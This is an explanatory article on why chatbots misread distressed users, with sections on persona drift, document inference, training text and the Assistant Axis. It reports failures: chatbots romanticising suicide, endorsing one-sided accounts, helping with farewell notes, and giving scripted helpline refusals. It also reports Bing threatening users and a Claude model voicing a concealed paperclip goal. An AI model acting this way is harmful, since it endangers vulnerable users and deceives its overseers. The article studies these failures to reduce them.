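# Context-sensitivity failures of chatbots in conversations with emotionally distressed users

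## What does it mean for a chatbot to misread a distressed user?

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. People mostly use chatbots for everyday tasks such as planning, drafting letters or looking up facts, but some also write to them when they are grieving, frightened or thinking about suicide. A reply that would be harmless in another conversation can hurt someone in that state. A *context-sensitivity failure* is a reply that would suit some other setting or speaker but is wrong for this person in this conversation.

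The definition excludes errors that would be wrong whoever asked, such as an incorrect dose for a medicine. It also covers only what the chatbot writes. Identifying which training texts led to a given reply is a separate and harder problem, because researchers can rarely trace a reply to its source.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes a text and returns a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next. When a user sends a message, the software joins the *system prompt*, the conversation so far, and the new message, in that order, into one long text. The system prompt contains standing instructions written by the company running the chatbot, and users normally never see it. The model computes its probabilities, the software picks one of the likelier words or parts of words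 and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the reply.

The model can respond only to the text it receives. A friend on the telephone can hear that the user's voice is shaking and knows that it is two in the morning. The model has neither piece of information unless the user types it or the product adds it.

A model learns its probabilities in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. This includes encyclopaedias, computer code, angry posts, horror stories, and threads in which survivors of abuse talk to one another. After pretraining alone, a model can continue any of these in a matching style, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on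 the internet.

*Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant with a preferred way of behaving. Developers typically show the model examples of good replies, rate the replies it produces, and adjust it to produce more like the highly rated ones. When OpenAI revised how ChatGPT responds to distress in 2025, more than 170 clinicians helped. Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts and some rated the answers of different models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

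A *register* is the vocabulary, tone and manners that belong to a setting, such as a clinic or a ghost story. People change register without noticing. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected 178,858 posts by 14,040 Reddit users who had written in both venting and advice communities. The same people used markedly more all-or-nothing language and more words of distress when they vented, and wrote more tentatively and explained more of their reasoning when they wanted advice. A model tends to continue in the register that the preceding text suggests.

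A *persona* is the character whose words the model is producing at a given moment. Post-training gives a chatbot a default one, the helpful *assistant persona*, but a system prompt can instruct it to adopt another. Chi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about 3,000 of the Reddit posts, using the same posts in three conditions: no persona instruction, a line or two telling it to answer as a close friend, and a line or two telling it to answer as a licensed therapist. The friend agreed with the poster's account of events more often than the default assistant did, and the therapist agreed less often.

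A chatbot "misreads" a distressed user when its reply fits a situation other than the one the user is in. The term is shorthand and does not require the model to hold a false belief about the user.

### One message, three readings

Suppose a user opens a conversation with "I can't do another night of this" and nothing else.

That is a familiar kind of first post on a forum for people living with controlling partners. A fitting answer comes from someone who has had a similar partner and says that it happened to them too, that the poster isn't imagining it, and that people like that don't change. The poster chose the forum and knows that the strangers who answer there have histories of their own. If one reply goes too far, the next person may temper it.

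The message could also be a line of dialogue. A novelist who pastes it in and wants the next paragraph doesn't need sympathy. The character may have to sink further for the scene to work, and skilful prose would make that feel inevitable.

The message may also come from a real person who is alone late at night. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gathered written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, often because they could not get to a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. The sample is small and was recruited through one charity's website and newsletter, so it shows why some people do this but not how many. A suitable reply to such a person is short and warm, asks what has been happening, and asks plainly whether they are thinking about suicide.

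*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) grades chatbots' replies to distressed users against criteria written by clinicians. The criteria cover whether the chatbot notices a possible risk, asks clarifying questions, guides the user towards human help when needed, stays supportive and is open about the limits of an AI. Ajmani and colleagues, whose study included interviews with 16 mental health experts, say more generally that a responsible reply leaves the person readier to take a positive step and less likely to take a harmful one.

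If the person alone at night received the novelist's paragraph, it would confirm their despair and elaborate on it. If they received the forum reply, the chatbot would be claiming a past it never had and judging a partner nobody had mentioned, with no other members there to disagree. Swaps in the opposite direction usually do less harm. A novelist who gets a helpline number loses a minute. But someone who only wanted to complain about a bad week may feel dismissed by the same number and stop talking, which is harmful if the week was worse than they let on.

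There are more than three possible readings. "This" might refer to a newborn who won't sleep, or a run of hospital shifts. Asking what has been going on suits nearly all of them, so a chatbot has good reason to ask before it settles on one.

### The forms that failure takes

The most obvious failure is a harmful tone, where the reply takes on the hopelessness, contempt or dark romance of the writing it resembles. Belli and colleagues note that recent deaths have drawn attention to chatbots that romanticised suicidal thoughts.

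Agreement with a one-sided account is much harder to spot, since it is usually worded kindly. *Endorsement* means agreeing with the user's version of what happened and who is to blame. "That sounds exhausting, no wonder you're worn out" only comforts the user, whereas "He is doing this to you on purpose" endorses an accusation after hearing one side. *Reframing* works in the opposite direction, by offering the user another way to understand the situation. Chi and colleagues had language models score 8,930 replies for nine behaviours and checked which behaviours were correlated. The endorsing behaviours were almost unrelated to the comforting ones (a correlation of 0.04), so knowing that a reply is warm barely helps predict whether it endorses. Each comforting behaviour appeared in at least 80% of the replies, and each endorsing one in 19% to 40%. Some of this endorsement may be appropriate,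 because a person who accurately describes real abuse needs someone to believe them. But a model that has only the user's side cannot easily tell that case from a one-sided account of a quarrel.

Sometimes a chatbot does what the user asked but misses why they asked. Ajmani and colleagues recall a test in which a user mentioned losing a job and then asked a factual question that hinted at suicide; GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, supplied the facts. This kind of misreading has persisted longer than some others. Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI systems behave, published a large evaluation in August 2026 and found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the behaviours that still worried its researchers arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when its details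 suggested that it was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped write farewell notes.

Finally, a chatbot can withdraw by refusing to go on, or by reciting a helpline number and a stock sentence of concern whatever the person says next. Helplines reduce immediate risk for those who call, but Ajmani and colleagues point to earlier research in which few people used a helpline when it appeared without regard to context. Belli and colleagues add that a reply that is safe once can become harmful when the chatbot repeats it throughout a conversation without ever addressing the risk. Such caution can leave a person worse off than a clumsier but more attentive answer would.

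One reply can fail in more than one of these ways, and fixing one failure can worsen another. For example, training a model to flag possible crises more readily can also make it more likely to give a scripted reply.

### Testing without putting anyone at risk

Researchers can't ethically test an untested chatbot on suicidal people, so most use *simulated users*, which are language models instructed to play a distressed person. Belli and colleagues, most of whom work at the mental health company Spring Health, built 100 such characters with clinicians: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk, and 10 at no risk, as a control. Each character holds *multi-turn* conversations with the chatbot, meaning conversations with several exchanges, because people often mention suicidal thoughts late or in passing.

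The first simulated users were not very lifelike, writing correct messages of many paragraphs and thanking the chatbot profusely. The researchers then instructed them to write in character and to leave when they expected nothing more useful from the conversation. After that change, many left in apparent frustration.

An *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria, then grades the transcripts. In VERA-MH, the judge works through up to 35 questions, nearly all yes-or-no, starting with the most serious harms. Once it finds a fault, it rates that part of the conversation and moves on to the next criterion, so every poor rating can be traced to a specific fault. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, trained clinicians rating the same conversations agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with clinicians at least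 as well.

That supports using the judge in place of a clinician, but it doesn't show how a reply would affect a real person. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists assess its models' replies in serious situations, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so a small gap between two models' scores may not reflect a real difference.

Transluce worked on a larger scale, with 157 simulated users, 77 model variants and more than 50,000 conversations. To make the simulations more realistic, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, about how real users talk to the companies' chatbots about mental health.

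### How many people write to chatbots in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (an abnormally elevated and driven state). The company also estimated that about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which it treats as a warning of unhealthy reliance.

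ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so these small shares amount to roughly 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the two figures can't be added to get a total. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the shares had stayed the same, the counts would be about 1.5 million and 700,000.

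OpenAI warns that such estimates are uncertain because rare events are hard to count. Suppose 15 in 10,000 users are at risk, and a detector flags all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users. About 10 of its 25 flags would then be false. The estimate can also be too low, because the 0.15% covers only explicit signs, and a message like "I can't do another night of this" contains none.

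Outside emergencies, the share of chatbot conversations that count as being about mental health depends mostly on the definition. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied two definitions to the same 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The narrower one, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, covered 0.21% of them, while the broader one, which included any mental health content, covered 4.90%. About a third of the conversations that the classifier flagged were false alarms when checked against human coding, according to the summary in epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), so the gap between the two figures is more reliable than either figure. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that mental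 health made up a larger share of conversations for participants who scored 10 or higher on a standard depression questionnaire (5.7%) than for those who scored lower (3.1%).

Surveys of people find much higher rates of mental health use than counts of conversations do, since one conversation can be enough for a person to count as a user. In the United States, 24% of the adults surveyed for *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* used language models for their mental health. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, cites about 37% for adults in the United Kingdom and 28% for an Australian community sample. Use again rises with distress. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for mental health support, as had almost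 half of those in severe psychological distress.

Estimates vary most for young people. In November 2025 the research organisation RAND surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, and 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier (*Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, 2026). *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England said they used chatbots for that purpose. The countries and ages differ, but the wording of the questions probably explains some of the gap. A teenager who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam may well answer yes to RAND's question and no to the English one.

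The two surveys also differ on how alone these young people are. Nearly all the English students who used chatbots this way were also getting help from friends, family or professionals. Of the young Americans who did so, 63% had told nobody about it, and 92% said the advice was at least somewhat helpful. RAND cautions that the high rating may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter more than the quality of the advice. If so, many of these users could receive a bad reply without recognising it, and their parents and doctors wouldn't know to ask about their chatbot use.

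## How does training on internet text give a chatbot the voice of a forum or a dark story?

To predict the next word of a text, a language model needs some sense of what kind of text it is. "She heard a step on the stair" would continue differently in a ghost story than in a police statement. Ordinary pretraining doesn't label texts by kind, so the model has to rely on vocabulary, layout and how people address one another. The model treats a chatbot conversation as another text to continue. According to one influential account, a chatbot takes on the voice of a forum or a dark story because the conversation has come to resemble one.

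### Inferring the kind of text

The account fits in one line:

P(reply | conversation) = sum over settings of P(setting | conversation) × P(reply | setting, conversation)

P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given". A setting is a kind of text, such as a helpline transcript or a horror story. The first factor on the right is how likely that setting is, given the conversation so far. The second is how likely the reply would be in that setting. Multiplying the two for each setting and adding the results gives the overall probability of the reply.

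*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples. Suppose a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the most likely next word is "Polish". The prompt contains no request for a nationality, but its lines resemble short biographies, where a nationality tends to follow a name.

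To study this exactly, the researchers generated artificial documents, each from a hidden "concept". They proved that a perfect predictor of such documents converges on the right concept as it sees more examples, as long as that concept differs enough from the others. Small models trained on these documents also learned from examples in their prompts. The proof doesn't cover real web text, which is far messier.

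In the original formula, the concepts can vary continuously. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes the formula as a sum, as above, and gives writing style as one example of what a model might infer. The formula describes a model's output, not necessarily its inner parts, so a model may behave roughly as if it had a list of settings without containing anything like one. *R²A* (2026) similarly splits behaviour into selecting a persona and acting it out, and notes that the two need not be separate modules.

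### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conversation can belong to only three settings. At the start, the model gives 90% of the weight to a helper transcript (a calm, competent helper answering someone in difficulty), 8% to a support forum and 2% to dark fiction. The user then sends a bleak, stylised message. Messages like this are 4 times as likely in a support forum as in a helper transcript, and 10 times as likely in dark fiction as in a helper transcript.

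The update multiplies each weight by how well its setting fits the message. The helper transcript stays at 90, the forum goes from 8 to 32, and fiction goes from 2 to 20. Dividing by their total, 142, gives shares of about 63%, 23% and 14%. A second message like the first brings the weights to 90, 128 and 200, or about 22%, 31% and 48%, so fiction has gone from the least likely setting to the most likely.

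The second half of the formula uses these weights to calculate the chance of a given kind of reply. If a hopeless reply has a 1% chance in a helper transcript, 20% in a forum and 60% in dark fiction, its overall chance is 3.7% before the first message, 14% after it and 35% after the second. Even then, about two replies in three would not be hopeless, and a user who regenerated the reply might well get a kind one.

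Fiction's weight overtakes the forum's because each message multiplies fiction's weight by 10 and the forum's by only 4. So a kind of writing that is rare in the training text can still come to shape the chatbot's replies, if the user's messages are much more typical of it than of other kinds.

Post-training gives the helper a much higher starting weight relative to the forum and fiction. In the right-hand column below, those two start with a hundredth of their earlier weight.

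| Bleak messages so far | Helper / forum / fiction, starting at 90% helper | Helper / forum / fiction, starting at 99.9% helper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 / 8 / 2 | 99.9 / 0.08 / 0.02 |
| 1 | 63 / 23 / 14 | 99.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 |
| 2 | 22 / 31 / 48 | 97 / 1 / 2 |
| 3 | 3 / 20 / 77 | 80 / 4 / 16 |
| 4 | under 1 / 9 / 90 | 31 / 6 / 62 |

The hundredfold cut delays the takeover by only about two messages, because two messages that each favour fiction tenfold together favour it a hundredfold, which cancels the cut. A test that stopped after two messages would find almost nothing wrong with the second model.

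Post-training could also change the multipliers. If its examples included many conversations in which a person writes bleakly and the assistant stays steady, bleak messages would no longer be unusual in a helper transcript. If the multipliers were 1, the weights would stay the same however many bleak messages the user sent. By the same logic, a model trained to help only with recipes and spreadsheets could start with a very high helper weight and still lose it quickly.

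The chatbot's own replies also count as evidence, because they become part of the text that the model continues. A reply that sounds like a forum post makes another one more likely, while a steady reply makes one less likely. The system prompt is part of that text too, which would explain why the friend and therapist instructions in Chi and colleagues' experiment changed the replies.

### Does evidence really add up like this?

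The example assumes that every message counts in full. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small post-trained model from Meta, up to 128 made-up exchanges in which the assistant answered questions about itself in a particular persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same persona.

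The answers barely changed at first, then changed quickly, then levelled off. A formula with starting odds and accumulating evidence predicted the probabilities on data the researchers had held back, with a correlation of 0.98. But the evidence built up more slowly than in the table, because each further example added less than the one before. If the evidence grew with the square root of the number of messages (again an invented figure), a shift that takes two messages in the table would take four, and one that takes four would take sixteen.

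This experiment is good evidence for the general account, but weaker evidence about distressed users. In the made-up exchanges, the assistant was already answering in the unwanted persona, which is a much more direct cue than a user's unhappy tone. The answers were also only yes or no. Nobody has measured the multipliers for a real message such as "I can't do another night of this". If the multipliers can take any value, the formula can be made to fit nearly any behaviour after the fact, so it is useful only when it predicts something in advance, as it did here.

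### From toxic prompts to web addresses

Researchers noticed early that language models tend to match the style of the text they are given. In 2020, a test called RealToxicityPrompts gave models the openings of sentences from the web and scored the continuations for toxic content such as insults and threats. Even innocuous openings sometimes led to toxic text. The models had therefore learned toxic language, but the test didn't show what triggered it.

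Two years later, an art project varied the training text directly. Internet artist Morry Kolman and developer Alex Petros used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They told Tech Brew, in *Fan of r/AmItheAsshole?*, that they trained three versions of GPT-3: one on all the posts, one only on posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and one only on posts whose writers it had absolved. The version trained on blame produced a rude condemnation of a user who had brought chicken soup to a sick friend. The version trained on absolution produced excuses. The project made its point as a joke and included no measurements, but Kolman and Petros knew exactly how the training text differed between versions, which isn't known for most commercial chatbots.

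Experiments have shown that a cue about where a text comes from can change a model's output without any change to the model. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with the source website's address in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They then had models write 4,096 passages with no prompt and another 4,096 after the address of English Wikipedia, and scored the passages with a program that detects toxic comments. The address made the passages less toxic, even for a model trained without addresses, though the effect was larger for the one trained with them.

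Cues about a text's source can also affect how accurately a model answers questions. A model trained with web addresses got 53.6% of a set of common-sense questions right when they were preceded by the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% when they were preceded by the address of a trivia site. The models tested were small and had no post-training, and none of the texts came from people in distress. Still, an address was enough to change the model's answers, which is hard to explain unless the model treats text from different sources differently.

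### Settings and characters

A setting usually suggests certain characters. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, with the training text supplying the characters and plots. The opening instructions outline a character, and the conversation then adds to or replaces that outline, so a user can lead the chatbot into a different role "deliberately or unwittingly". The love triangle, for example, is a familiar plot, so a chatbot given suitable cues will begin to play the rejected lover. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told some users that it loved them and threatened others.

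A model doesn't commit to one character in advance, so comparing it to an actor who has learned a role is misleading. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object has one in mind from the start, whereas a chatbot produces each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object several times, the chatbot may name a different one each time, all of them consistent with its answers. Similarly, a bleak conversation may be consistent with a patient counsellor, a weary fellow sufferer and a doomed narrator, and the user happens to get a reply from one of them.

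Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah extended the idea to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas and that post-training selects and refines one, the assistant. In their formal version, which uses the same arithmetic as the worked example, pretraining supplies a range of possible assistants, from helpful to rude or manipulative. Each training example raises the weight of those that would have given the desired answer and lowers the weight of the rest. A range of possible assistants remains after training, so the conversation can shift the weights further.

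Marks and colleagues give several examples of pretraining text still influencing a model's behavior after post-training. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person and that it was wearing a blazer and a tie. In another test, the experimenters wrote the first few words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which were about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued that its goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories and essays about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that post-training taught the model to want paperclips. The more likely explanation is that an AI with a secret goal is a familiar character in those stories and essays, and the model wrote what that character usually says.

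They are unsure how complete the account is. Post-training can teach abilities that no persona in the pretraining text had, and a model may sometimes drop out of character. Other researchers have looked for the assistant persona by measuring the model's internal activity. Under this account, a conversation can move the persona, but it is still unclear how far an ordinary conversation with a distressed user moves it.

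### What the training text contains

This can happen only because the training text includes forums and dark stories. It is hard to determine what share of the text each makes up.

GPT-3's training data is among the better documented. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that 60% came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, 22% from a collection called WebText2, and 8% from each of two sets of books. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes WebText as built from highly upvoted links on Reddit, so the 22% is better read as a measure of what Reddit users recommended than of how they talk to one another.

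Some newer collections of training text include Reddit conversations. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audits six widely used collections. Dolma, an open collection, mixes web pages, books, code and papers with forums and social media. BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, contains 1.28 billion tokens (words or parts of words), less than 1% of the 156 billion in C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl. The web pages in C4 can also contain stories.

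*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists blogspot.com, which hosts personal blogs, and fandom.com, which hosts fan-made encyclopaedias, among the most frequent sites in Common Crawl in December 2025. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes a lot of social media and any private support group behind a login. Developers usually filter it further to remove duplicates and material such as hate-filled forums and adult sites. An open support forum could remain after this filtering.

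*Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a web corpus by topic and by format. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the corpus by format, while entertainment made up 8.1% and health 6.5% by topic. The filters that developers use to select better pages can change these shares. One filter for educational value cut entertainment to 1.6% and raised health to 14.3%, while another raised both only slightly, to 8.8% and 7.6%. So two developers who start from the same archive can end up with noticeably different mixtures of voices.

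Those categories are too broad to answer this question. A blog post may be a diary of depression or a product review, and "health" covers hospital leaflets as well as people describing their symptoms. We know of no published figure for the share of Reddit posts, support forums or fan fiction in these collections, although one may exist. The worked example suggests that such a figure would be only part of the answer. A setting that starts with 2% of the weight can come to dominate within two messages, depending on how closely a distressed person's writing resembles it.

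### Do models copy the person they are talking to?

If a model continues in the style of the text before it, it should pick up the user's style. People who talk to each other also drift towards the same small words, sentence lengths and names for things, mostly without noticing, a tendency linguists call convergence.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested 16 models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, half of them before post-training and half after. The models took over one side of existing conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues for language learners. For each model-written line, the researchers measured how closely its length and function words (such as "the", "not" and "but") matched those of the preceding line, and how many words and names it reused. They compared it with the original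 human line and with a random line.

The models nearly always matched their partners better than the random lines did, and often better than the humans did. In 38 of the 48 combinations of a model and a set of conversations, the model reused significantly more of the preceding line's words than the human reply did. Post-trained models copied less than the others on most measures, though they repeated names more. Some of the apparent copying was accidental. For example, a Llama model rarely used words like "some" or "many" whatever its partner said, so it seemed to match every partner who didn't use them either.

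Blevins and colleagues suspect that models copy the style of a conversation because of pretraining. Much of the training text consists of whole documents, often by a single author, in a consistent style, so a model that keeps to the style of the preceding text will predict them well. Copying is weaker after post-training, which fits this hypothesis. They also found that models, like people, tended to match the earlier lines of their own role more closely than their partner's. This tendency helps a chatbot if its earlier replies were steady, but it would also help a bad register persist once the chatbot had adopted one.

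Those conversations were scripts, interviews and exercises. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. A word's score is how often ChatGPT uses it when the user has just used it, minus how often ChatGPT uses it overall. For example, a noun that appears in 10% of all replies but in 54% of replies to messages containing it scores 0.44.

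In English, ChatGPT scored 0.44 on common nouns, against 0.14 for its users and 0.10 to 0.13 for people talking to people. On function words it scored about twice as high as its users. The gap held in all eight languages. Its highest function-word score by far was for negations such as "no" and "never", at 0.21, compared with 0.08 for users. The result for negations is worth following up because despairing messages are often full of them, but Blevins did not study distress, and a reassuring sentence like "you're not to blame" also contains a negation.

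The chatbot's use of words like "the" and "but" did not steadily grow closer to the user's as conversations went on. Of 32 trends over successive turns, 10 were statistically significant, and they went in both directions. This counts against the idea that the chatbot sounds more like the user with every message. It counts less against the document-inference account, which concerns whole registers, because a chatbot can switch register without changing how closely it matches the user on these words.

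### Replies to real posts from support forums

The evidence that is hardest to explain with this account comes from support forums. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (Saha, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compares three models' answers to 24,114 posts from 55 Reddit mental health communities with 138,758 replies written by community members. If a forum post simply led a model to write like a forum member, the two sets should have sounded alike.

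The models didn't write like the forum's members. GPT-4-Turbo, the OpenAI model used for most of the results, used "I" and "me" 70% less, swore 99% less and expressed 90% less anger. Its answers were longer and more formal, and took about 11 years of schooling to read, compared with about 7 for the members' answers. Members told stories from their own lives and asked the poster questions. The model gave everyone much the same structured advice, such as seeing a therapist or joining a support group, and didn't ask for clarification in the sample the researchers read closely.

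Yet the model matched the individual poster's style 9% more closely than the members did, and its answers contained 74% more words of sadness. It seems to have adapted to the poster while keeping the manner of an assistant. In the worked example, a model with a very strong helper setting would behave this way after one message. Saha and colleagues collected only single replies, so we can't tell from their results what would have happened by the fifth reply.

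A chatbot can avoid sounding like a forum and still not sound like a therapist. Chiang, Laban and Gunes (2025), in *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?*, compared the replies of a small robot running GPT-3.5 with answers that licensed therapists had written on a counselling website. They matched replies and answers by topic and used three programs to score how similar they were in meaning, with higher scores for closer matches. Two programs gave high scores, about 0.74 to 0.91, and the third gave low ones, 0.13 to 0.35.

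The disagreement supports few conclusions. The two high-scoring programs may have responded mostly to shared vocabulary. The robot had also spoken with 21 university students in a structured exercise about good and bad experiences, while the therapists had answered strangers with marital, sexual and psychiatric troubles. Over 90% of the students' remarks that could be matched fell under a single topic.

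### Tracing a reply back to its source

Developers can deliberately train a model to write like a forum. *LLUMI* (2026), a project to help people write supportive replies, did this using Reddit votes. It treated upvotes minus downvotes as a sign of how supportive a mental health community found a comment. It trained a model on comments scored this way, then on 4,390 pairs of replies in which one was preferred over the other. In many pairs, the preferred reply was a popular human comment and the other was written by the model.

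*Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) reports that before post-training, models answered nearly every mental health question by suggesting ways to soothe oneself or by reframing the problem. After post-training towards the views of Reddit communities, they favoured different ways of coping for different kinds of trouble. Because the researchers chose the text and saw the behaviour change, the link between the two is much better established than in a finished commercial chatbot. The result also shows that forum text can make replies more varied and specific, which is a reason not to treat its presence in training as a mistake.

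Working backwards from a reply to its source is much harder. One method is to search for its exact wording in a large index of likely training text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes an index of 14 sources, including Reddit posts and comments up to the end of 2022 and a collection of self-published fiction. Its makers built it to study why AI writing sounds the way it does, using it as a stand-in for pretraining data they cannot see. A match shows that a phrase was common in some source before the model existed, but not that the model learned it there. The sentences that matter most in a conversation with a distressed person often appear in many kinds of writing, as "you deserve better than this" does in forums, novels, advice columns and song lyrics.

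The paperclips were easier to trace to a source because few kinds of text mention them as a secret goal. A harmful reply to a distressed user will rarely contain such a clear clue to its source. No known study traces such replies to particular online communities, so the claim that a given reply came from survivor forums or dark fiction is still an inference from the reply's resemblance to those sources and from experiments with other kinds of text. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text includes support forums, give both the same post-training, and compare how they answer the same distressed users over several messages.

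## Why do emotional conversations pull a model out of its assistant role?

If the assistant is only the most likely of the many characters a model can produce, some conversations should make other characters more likely. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. In each model's internal activity, they found a direction that separates its ordinary replies from replies in which it plays another character. Coding questions kept the models near the assistant end of this direction, while conversations in which users talked through emotional troubles tended to move them away from it, a movement called *persona drift*.

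### Turning characters into directions

A language model processes text in layers. For every word or part of a word, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. Each list describes a point in space, so researchers can check whether the activations for one kind of reply lie in a different place from those for another.

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues used this idea to build *persona vectors*, which each represent a character trait. To build one for sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), they gave a model system prompts that encouraged the trait and others that discouraged it. They averaged the activations over each set of replies, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction. Movement in that direction during a conversation suggests that the trait is getting stronger. Researchers can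 also use the vector for *steering*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait and subtracting it suppresses the trait, without retraining.

Lu and colleagues did something similar for whole characters. They compiled a list of 275 roles, from editors and tutors to ghosts and hives, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of a language model. They paired each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, so each role produced 1,200 replies. An LLM judge picked out the replies in which the model had taken on the role. They then averaged the activations over those replies, at a layer halfway through the model, to get a *role vector*. They computed separate vectors for replies in which the model fully became the character and those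 in which it still called itself an AI, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, the first 8 in Qwen and the first 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for spaces with thousands of dimensions.

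The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. When the models answered the questions as themselves, their activations were almost at the extreme of the consultants' end. On the other leading components, these activations were well within the range of the roles.

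So the largest difference between characters, as these models represent them, seems to be how much each one resembles the assistant. To measure this more directly, Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* by subtraction:

axis = average activations of ordinary replies − average of the fully played roles

As a made-up example, suppose each activation consisted of only two numbers. Ordinary replies average (5, 3), and the model's replies are at (0, 5) when it plays a ghost, (1, 1) when it plays a bard and (2, 3) when it plays a tutor. The three roles average (1, 3). Subtracting the role average from (5, 3) gives (4, 0), an arrow that points along the first number. Once the arrow is scaled to length 1, a reply's position on the axis (its *projection*) equals its first number: 0 for the ghost, 2 for the tutor and 5 for an average ordinary reply. The second number doesn't affect this position,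 so two replies can have the same position and still be very different.

The subtraction is safer than the first component because the first component depends on which roles the analysis includes. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used a different set of social roles, ranked from small-scale to large-scale. Its first component followed that ranking, with the default assistant somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues had a related problem with Llama 3.1 70B, where the first component did not clearly separate the assistant from other characters.

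### Was the axis there before post-training?

Google has released Gemma 2 27B in two versions, a base model and a post-trained model. Lu and colleagues ran the same role-playing replies through the base model and repeated the analysis. The first three components pointed in nearly the same directions as in the post-trained model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For every role, the vectors from the two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The base model had no training as an assistant, so it must have learned to tell these kinds of speaker apart in pretraining.

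That comparison is limited because both versions processed the same text, which the post-trained model had written. The result shows that the base model distinguishes an analyst's words from a ghost's when processing them. It doesn't show that the base model would write in either voice.

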